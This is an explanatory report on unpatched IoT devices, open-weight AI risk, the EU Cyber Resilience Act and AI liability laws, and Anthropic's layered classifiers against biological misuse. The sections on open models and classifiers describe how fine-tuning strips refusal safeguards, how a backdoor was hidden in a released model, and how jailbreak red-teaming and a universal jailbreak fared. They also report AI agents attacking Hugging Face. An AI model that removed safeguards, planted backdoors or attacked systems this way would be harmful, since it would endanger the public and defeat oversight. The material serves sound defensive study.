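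The shop's owner would probably never have noticed the attack, because the camera would have gone on filming. If 200,000 devices had shared a one-terabit-per-second attack equally, each would have sent about 5 megabits per second, roughly what streaming one high-definition film uses. Restarting the camera removed Mirai, which was stored only in working memory, but other infected devices could find and reinfect it within minutes. On some models, the owner could change the password for the camera's web page but not the one Mirai used, which the maker had hard-coded. Owners also had little reason to investigate, because the attacks harmed other people.

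Unlike people attacking Windows or Chrome, Mirai's operators needed almost no effort to compromise each device, and they then directed all the devices at one target. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques could take over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended organizations.

At the end of September 2016, one of Mirai's creators published its source code, and other people wrote variants that competed for the same devices. Three Americans pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but by then anybody could use the code. One variant crashed the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in November 2016. Deutsche Telekom had supplied those routers and could update them, so it sent out a fix within days.

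### Why some devices never get a patch

Someone has to write a patch, and there has to be a way to deliver it. The company whose name is on a cheap camera may have bought the electronics and software from another firm, and may not have the source code. Makers also go out of business, or stop supporting a product a few years after selling it. Some devices have no way to install an update. Others require the owner to find a file on the maker's website and install it by hand, which few people do.

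A different problem with expensive equipment is that it outlasts its software. A hospital that bought a Windows XP scanner in 2010 and planned to use it for 12 years would have had patches for only the first four, because support for XP ended in 2014.

Safety certification can also discourage software changes. The maker of a medical device or a railway controller has tested one version and had regulators approve it. Any change means more testing, and a mistake could hurt somebody. American regulators have told medical device makers that routine security patches usually need no new approval. But the maker still has to check that the patched device works, and a hospital that installs a patch itself may lose the maker's support.

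### Isolation, replacement and deadlines

The owner of a device like this can isolate it. The web shop could put its camera on a separate network that accepts no connections from the internet, and the hospital could let its scanner contact only the computer that stores the images. This is inexpensive and doesn't require fixing the device's flaws. But it makes the device less convenient, because the shop's owner can no longer view the camera from home without a secure way into that network. The isolation also lasts only until somebody connects the two networks again, perhaps so that a technician can work remotely.

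Isolation doesn't work for edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, because they connect an organization's network to the internet. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malware that Chinese state hackers had put on hundreds of American routers, most of which were no longer supported by their makers. Restarting a router undid the fix and left the device open to the same attack.

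The remaining remedy is to replace the device. On 5 February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to do this, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices*, gives them 12 to 18 months to replace edge devices that no longer get security updates. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* lists these steps:

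1. Agencies update any supported device that is running outdated software at once.
2. Within three months, they list their unsupported devices.
3. Within 12 months, they remove those that had already lost support.
4. Within 18 months, they replace all the unsupported devices they have identified.
5. Within 24 months, they have a permanent process for finding such devices.

The first deadline for removal is in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether agencies will meet it. The order does not apply to hospitals, private companies or homes. Owners can plan a replacement only if the maker announces when support will end. New European law sets minimum support periods for many products.

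### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that safeguards run by the provider are "no longer universally enforceable", as described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

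Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so it remains when the weights are published, but anyone can then train a copy further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards withstand further training and found that people could consistently undo them within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models.

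People with good intentions can also weaken a model. Microsoft and NVIDIA note that adapting a model to a company's needs, or compressing it to run on cheaper machines, may damage its protections while leaving its abilities intact. Others may alter a copy on purpose. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented processor to hide a backdoor in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a digital signature, which would expose a tampered copy. But a valid signature doesn't show that the original was safe, as SolarWinds customers found.

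### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. The research organization Epoch AI estimates how long open models take to catch up, using a combined index of many tests, and lists its results by date in *Open-weight models*, while AISI measures only skill at cyberattacks.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Delay |
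|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, open models of 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's later range is narrower than its earlier one, but Epoch's latest figure for cyber skills is at the top of that range, and Epoch's general figure has grown slightly. The true delay may also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and suggested that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

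Organizations typically need 43 days to completely fix a known exploited flaw, so a four-month delay would help many of them, but not the owner of a camera that will never get a patch.

We also can't infer much about sudden jumps from a delay measured in months. If the delay were always four to seven months, an open model should have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, then the strongest open model at cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test that uses 41 flaws in Chrome's script engine, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. Those models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

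Safeguards on closed models may explain some of the gap. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models, though this is unproven. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about attacks, so such training would pass on general skills but few offensive ones. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow down the open ones.

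The gap has not kept open models harmless. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users could install the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So an open model can now do a version of the work that Anthropic tested on Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer can't take back an open-weight model, so it has to judge the risk before release, including the risk from versions that attackers could make. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.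 They then played this attacker and trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make them.

Retraining easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests and preserved its general abilities. The researchers also trained it in biology and in breaking into computers, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. A model rated "High" in biology would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

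On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly improved its cyber skills. In five simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. A group of OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

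This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, which had been the usual practice. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and that a cleverer attacker might get more out of the model. The test also measured what people could do with the methods and computing prices of August 2025, and attackers will still have the same file years later, when both have improved.

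OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger because, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near its level. That argument is sound for a single release, but it can fail over several. Suppose a score of 100 on some test marks a dangerous model, and the best open model scores 70. A developer can release a model that scores 73 and truthfully claim that it adds little. The next developer can then release one that scores 76, and the tenth release reaches 100 although none added more than three points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended that developers also consider a model's total risk.

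Open models have improved quickly since then. In the tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training stops a model from giving out what it knows, but the knowledge remains, and further training can uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning it at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on the same data with most of the documents related to biological weapons removed.

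The filters first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in the final stage. A milder version sent some of these documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

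The researchers then tested the models' knowledge with harmless questions about subjects close to the dangerous ones. The usual set of questions was a poor test, because a model could score 46 percent just by picking the longest of the four answers. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a stricter version, where the model never saw the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

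The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier protections. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text, as a company might do to adapt a model for its own use, also quickly broke down the earlier protections but did not affect the filtered models.

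Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data resembles Android's switch to memory-safe languages. Developers who train a model to refuse have to anticipate how people will ask, much as developers who design a mitigation have to anticipate how attackers will use a memory error. Removing the knowledge works even against requests that nobody has thought of. But a Rust compiler applies an exact rule to every line, and nobody has an exact rule for which biology papers are dangerous, so a filter will miss some harmful documents and remove many useful ones.

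A user can also put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied with the question. Adding another protection helped, but none of the defenses they tried held against their strongest combination of attacks. They point out that the loss may be limited, because a person who can find a document can also read it without the model. They also admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The data may be the expensive part, since the set of questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to create.

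Filtering training data doesn't prevent bad conduct that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abuse. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on its biology scores. The evidence for thorough filtering comes from small models, which were weaker than other open models of their size. A large model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

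Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in 2026. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the changes. It still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. The small effect isn't surprising, because a model that writes good programs has already learned most of what it needs to find mistakes in them. Knowledge of particular germs is probably easier to separate from the rest of biology.

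### How long a released model stays dangerous

Old devices eventually disappear. If owners throw out a tenth of the remaining cameras each year, about 35 percent are left after ten years, and the botnet that depends on them shrinks too. Model weights do not wear out, so a copy made in ten years will work exactly as the original did on the day of release.

A released model does become outdated, though. Once people can download a stronger one, the older model gives an attacker nothing extra. In computer security, time also helps defenders if they patch the flaws an older model would have found. But an open model that can break into the web shop's camera today will still be able to for as long as the camera is in use. Biology is worse in this respect, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than writing a patch.

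### The case for openness

Open models have advantages, which AISI also lists. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and nobody can change or withdraw a model the hospital depends on. Researchers can study how a model works inside, which some of AISI's own safety work requires. Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, at their makers' advertised prices.

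Attackers also benefit from the low price. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to CrowdStrike researchers, hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

Moonshot argues that open models help people secure old, neglected systems, which would include some devices their makers have abandoned. When OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is strongest for organizations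 like his own, which have skilled staff and can change their systems quickly.

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reviewed the model's security risks and warned organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems, much as a researcher gives a software maker time to write a patch. Tencent reduced the cyber skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The leading open models in AISI's tests came from Chinese companies, so such choices could lengthen the delay before the public gets the next dangerous ability.

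## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and who pays for insecure software

The makers of the cameras that Mirai infected had little reason to secure them once they were sold, and the owners barely noticed the attacks. The websites that the attacks took down had no dealings with either. In 2024 the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to maintain the security of their products for years after the sale. A manufacturer that fails to do this can face a large fine, but the fine doesn't go to the people the product harmed.

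### Why insecure software sold well

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper, which compared a defender's testing hours with an attacker's, is mostly about incentives, and its first example is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and it was almost impossible to meet. Banks there grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Those countries differ in other ways, but American banks had to pay for their mistakes, so they had a reason to spend money on security that worked.

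Software buyers also can't judge how secure a product is. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, so nobody sells a good car, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Someone choosing a camera for the web shop's packing room can compare prices and picture quality but can't see the factory password, so a maker that spends more on security can't charge more for it.

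Vendors also have a financial reason to release software quickly. People want the programs that other people use, and switching later is expensive, so the first product to attract many users may keep them for years. Anderson considered it rational in such markets to release a product early and fix it later. Digital spent nine years on its verified kernel while its customers moved to other machines.

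Finally, the victim is often not the person who could have prevented the harm. Anderson thought computer owners might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon. Write *C* for the cost of preventing a flaw, *H* for the harm it would do, and *s* for the share of that harm that falls on the maker. Prevention is worthwhile for everyone together if *H* > *C*, but it is worthwhile for the maker only if

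*s* × *H* > *C*.

If a maker would bear 2 percent of a $10 million harm, spending $1 million to prevent it would save the maker $200,000.

License terms kept *s* small. Software companies typically sold programs "as is" and limited their liability to about what the customer had paid. The Windows XP license set the limit at the price paid or five dollars, whichever was greater. Courts often enforced such terms. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled against Mortenson, a building contractor whose bidding software had a bug that made a bid $1.95 million too low. The software's maker had already sent a newer version to some customers who had run into the same bug, but the license limited Mortenson's recovery to the price of the program. People who weren't customers, such as Mirai's targets, never agreed to a license, but American law rarely lets them sue for purely financial losses.

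Customers still run into contractual limits on liability. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, which contracts usually can't excuse.

### What manufacturers must do

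The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another firm made it, so a camera brand can't pass responsibility to the factory. The Act applies whether or not the company is based in Europe, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

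The Act leaves out medical devices, cars and certified aircraft, which have their own rules, so it doesn't help the hospital with the old scanner. It also leaves out ordinary websites, so the web shop's missing invoice check wouldn't violate the Act, though the shop's camera is covered. If the shop sold through a phone app, the Act would also cover the server behind the app, provided the app couldn't work without that server.

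The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must assess the risks of its product and, where they apply, meet requirements that include these:

- The product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale.
- Its default settings are secure, and the owner can reset it to its original state.
- It controls who can log in.
- It can receive security updates, which install automatically unless the owner opts out.

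If the manufacturer considers a requirement inapplicable, it must justify that in writing. It must also check components it gets from others, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written.

Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. A company that goes out of business must warn its users, but nobody can make it write patches afterward.

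Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them, so the Act will not require changes to the cameras people own today.

Most manufacturers will assess their own products and then apply the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. "Important" products such as browsers, password managers and smart door locks face stricter checks. Makers of some of these can still assess themselves if they follow recognized standards, but Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reported in October 2026 that the standards were not yet available. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) had reported in August that a European standards body had begun the approval process for 17 of them. The first supporting standard came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published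 to support the Cyber Resilience Act*), leaving manufacturers less than 13 months to apply it.

### Reporting exploited flaws

One duty is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

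1. Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the product, the flaw and anything users can do.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it files a final report. For a severe incident, it has a month from the second step.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

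Suppose a customer tells a camera maker on Friday afternoon that its cameras are sending pictures to strangers. According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, which summarizes the European Commission's guidance, the time limit for reporting starts when a prompt first assessment makes the company reasonably certain that someone is exploiting a flaw in the product. If staff put off assessing the message until Monday, the report may already be late. But the company doesn't have to employ weekend staff, and a message that arrives unnoticed on Saturday doesn't start the time limit.

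This duty also covers older products, including those whose support has ended. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a camera it no longer supports, without having to fix the flaw. Owners could at least learn that they should throw the camera out.

Dan Jones wrote in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the deadline "passed quietly". ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), manufacturers for now type each report into a web form. The Commission's first assessment of the system isn't due until September 2028.

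Faster warnings help only customers who act on them. In an ENISA survey, 45 percent of companies that run computer systems for other organizations took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

Reporting flaws could also help attackers. In October 2023 more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that the planned reports would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could use or thieves could steal. The National Security Agency had already lost its EternalBlue exploit to theft. In exceptional cases the final law lets a manufacturer limit what ENISA sees at first and lets the national team delay passing a report on, but that team still receives the report.

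Legislators have not rewritten these duties since, but the proposed Digital Omnibus would let companies file incident reports under several EU laws in one place. According to Conventus Law, a severe-incident report under the Act could then also meet the reporting requirement in the EU's security law for essential services. A Council of the EU agenda shows that governments were still negotiating those provisions in 2026.

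### Fines and compensation

A manufacturer that breaks the main duties or fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2.5 percent limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €600 million. National authorities enforce the rules, so the deterrent depends on how often they act. If a company saves €1 million by neglecting its duties and has a 5 percent chance of a €15 million fine, its expected fine is €750,000, less than it saved. Governments keep the fines and may spend them on cybersecurity. From December 2027, consumer groups can also sue over breaches that harm consumers collectively.

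The EU adopted a second law, the new Product Liability Directive, on the same day. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. They can also claim for damage to private property and for the loss of data not used for work. No license can exclude this liability.

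A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a victim win a liability claim, because a court may presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. A third party's part in the harm, such as a hacker's attack, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

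But the directive would have done little for most victims in the earlier cases. Only individuals can claim, which rules out Delta, the hospital trusts and the web shop. Microsoft had patched Windows before WannaCry, and a maker isn't liable when the owner fails to install an update. A stranger who reads a customer's invoice destroys no data, so the customer would have to claim from the shop under privacy law.

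### The American route

In March 2023 the Biden administration's national cybersecurity strategy called for similar liability in the United States. The administration wanted Congress to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, and to protect companies that followed secure development practices from lawsuits. Congress never passed such a law.

CISA tried persuasion instead. In May 2024, 68 companies signed its voluntary Secure by Design pledge, and more than 250 eventually did. They promised to work for a year on seven goals, among them fewer default passwords, wider use of a second proof of identity, and fewer flaws of at least one common type. Some reported changes, such as Google, which began requiring a second proof of identity from users of its cloud service. But CISA couldn't punish companies that did nothing. Each company also chose its own measures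 and reported its own progress, so it's hard to tell what the pledge added to plans the companies already had. The two officials who had led the campaign left CISA in April 2025.

The government had more influence as a customer. Since 2022 it had required suppliers to attest that they developed software securely, and in January 2025 President Biden ordered them to send CISA evidence as well. President Trump canceled the evidence requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 the White House budget office let agencies decide whether to ask for attestations.

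The SolarWinds attack shows how American law compensates shareholders when software is insecure. The company agreed to pay $26 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who had lost money when the stock fell. The Securities and Exchange Commission also sued SolarWinds for misleading investors, then dropped the case in November 2025.

### Objections from industry and volunteers

Manufacturers complain most about cost. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby, asked the EU in *Digital simplification package Cyber* (2025) to drop the early warnings and exclude low-risk products. Jones, whose employer sells security software, pointed out that the engineers who write the 24-hour notice are often the ones working on the fix. But the early warning needs very little detail, and the smallest companies face no fine for sending it late. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that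 manufacturers' total compliance costs would be up to €29 billion and that fewer incidents would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year. Nobody can check the Commission's estimates before the main duties apply.

Open-source developers feared that the Act would make them liable for software they gave away. In 2023 the foundation behind the Python programming language warned that the draft could make it liable for code it earned nothing from. The final Act exempts people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for, and software its developers don't make money from. Donations don't count as making money unless they exceed the project's costs and the developers intend a profit. Foundations that support commercially important projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

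The Act makes companies responsible for the open-source software they build into their products, rather than the volunteers who write it. A company that uses curl in a camera must handle curl's flaws and share its fixes with the project. That could reduce the work for Daniel Stenberg's volunteers, provided companies send working code and not just more reports. It wouldn't have exposed the XZ backdoor, because companies taking ordinary care would have missed it.

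Others expect companies to produce paperwork instead of security. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of Copla, recalled a customer who got a well-known security certificate in three weeks, did nothing to earn it and felt no safer. Anderson warned that when vendors pay for their own evaluations, they look for the most lenient evaluator. Under the Act, manufacturers of riskier products also hire their own outside assessors. The Act's most useful duties are easier to verify, though. Anyone can check whether a camera still gets updates or whether every unit has the same password, and a ban on shared passwords alone would have stopped the method Mirai used.

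### What AI developers owe

The Cyber Resilience Act protects a product's users from attackers. When somebody misuses an AI model, the user is the attacker, and the victims may never have heard of the product. AI developers' duties therefore come from other laws.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce risks to the public, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An industry code that many developers have signed lists assistance with weapons and cyberattacks among those risks. Developers who publish a model's weights still have these duties. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

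California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Both laws let developers decide how strong their safeguards should be.

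| Law | Most a company can owe | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | €15 million or 2.5 percent of turnover | Governments |
| Product Liability Directive | No fixed limit | Injured people |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | The EU |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The state |

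The three AI laws punish a developer for breaking its duties, not for the harm its model does. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The top fine for one violation is $1 million. A developer that followed its plan would owe nothing under SB 53, even if its model helped somebody kill people.

Legislators have considered going further. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue for damages, but the governor vetoed it. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but withdrew it in 2025.

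That leaves victims with ordinary lawsuits. Under negligence law they would have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, even though a criminal chose to commit the act. In Europe they could try the Product Liability Directive, which rules out the excuse that a third party was also to blame. They would still have to show that the model was defective and that its help made a difference. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so a developer would surely argue that its model's answer was only information. No court has yet decided whether that argument holds.

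## Layered safeguards against biological misuse of AI models

The new American laws let AI developers decide how strong their safeguards should be. Anthropic had already decided this for biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with several layers of new protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company turned them on as a precaution because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections, but it could no longer rule that out.

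Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make, obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Biosecurity specialists told the company that making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and often fails, so an amateur would need the model's help repeatedly over a long time. The protections therefore mainly target universal jailbreaks, especially ones that produce detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain, and don't try to hide every isolated fact.

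Some evidence suggests that models can help amateurs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared people without a scientific background who wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet. Someone with a feasible plan would still have much to do before completing a successful experiment.

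### From question to answer

When a user sends Opus 4 a question about biology, it passes through these steps:

1. An input classifier reads the message and blocks it if it seems to be part of a weapons project.
2. The main model, which Anthropic has trained to refuse harmful requests, either refuses or begins to answer.
3. An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, and cuts it off if it looks harmful.
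4. Slower and more accurate classifiers later search stored conversations for anything the live ones missed.

The last step comes too late to block an answer, but Anthropic learns from it how often the live classifiers fail and can use it to find new jailbreaks. Anthropic also works with companies that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains the live classifiers. Researchers first write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example questions and answers of each kind. The researchers translate and reword these, add known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the result. When a new danger appears,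 they can edit the list and generate new examples.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Write *p*ₜ for its estimate, after the first *t* fragments of text, that the whole answer will turn out harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as

*p*ₜ > *c*,

where *c* is a cutoff that the researchers choose. Training penalizes the classifier for a wrong estimate at every *t*, so it learns to recognize a harmful answer early. This matters because the user has already read everything before the cutoff. A lower *c* stops harmful answers sooner but also interrupts more harmless ones.

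None of these layers protects a stolen copy of the model, which a thief could run without classifiers. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to authorize sensitive actions. It designed these measures to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, so an intelligence service might still steal the model.

### Testing the classifiers

In Anthropic's first large test, the invitation-only bounty round, 183 people tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. To grade the attempts, the researchers put the same questions to a version of the model without refusal training and listed the main points in its answers. An answer counted if it had at least half as much of this detail. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best participant got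 answers to six questions across all their reports.

The 3,000 hours usually cited for this test is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues put the most likely total at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent range of 3,242 to 7,417. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so the test showed only that classifiers can be strong at that rate of refusal.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a bug in the surrounding software kept sending some text to the user after the flag. The researchers did not count this as a classifier failure, though a real attacker would still have received the text.

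Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of protections. They counted an answer as a success if it was at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's.

| Protection | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16 percent |
| Refusal training | about 14 percent |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2 percent |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5 percent |

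The input classifier made most of the difference here, while refusal training added little. Even the unprotected model seldom gave a useful answer, probably because many of the prompts no longer matched the original question exactly.

The researchers then built a less strict version for chemical weapons that used less computing, and ran an automated test of it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had left out of its training. The share of attempts that succeeded was 86 percent with refusal training alone and less than 5 percent with the classifiers. The classifiers took 23.7 percent more computing and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was larger for chemistry questions.

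A block rate of 95 percent would not stop a patient person. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The attempts in the test were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker learns from each refusal. But no single method in the test worked on all ten questions, and an amateur needs help with many questions.

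Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate an attacker's chance of completing a project with many steps. Based on their best tester's six out of ten, they assumed a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and only a partial answer otherwise. If a project has ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With 20 steps, it is about 0.004 percent. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it overstates the protection because it treats the steps as independent and, in this version, gives the attacker one chance at each. In practice, an attacker who gets a poor answer can ask again, look in a textbook or try another company's model.

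In a week-long challenge in February 2025, the public tested a more usable version that refused few harmless requests. One participant found a universal jailbreak, which nobody had found for the less usable version.

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described its successor. The new classifiers judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A first check, which needs little computing and draws partly on the main model's internal activity, screens everything. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. The new system used a fortieth of the computing of the paper's baseline, which is a different system from the one with the 23.7 percent overhead. The new system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions as detailed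 as an unprotected model's, though some attacks may have got some of the answers, or less detailed ones.

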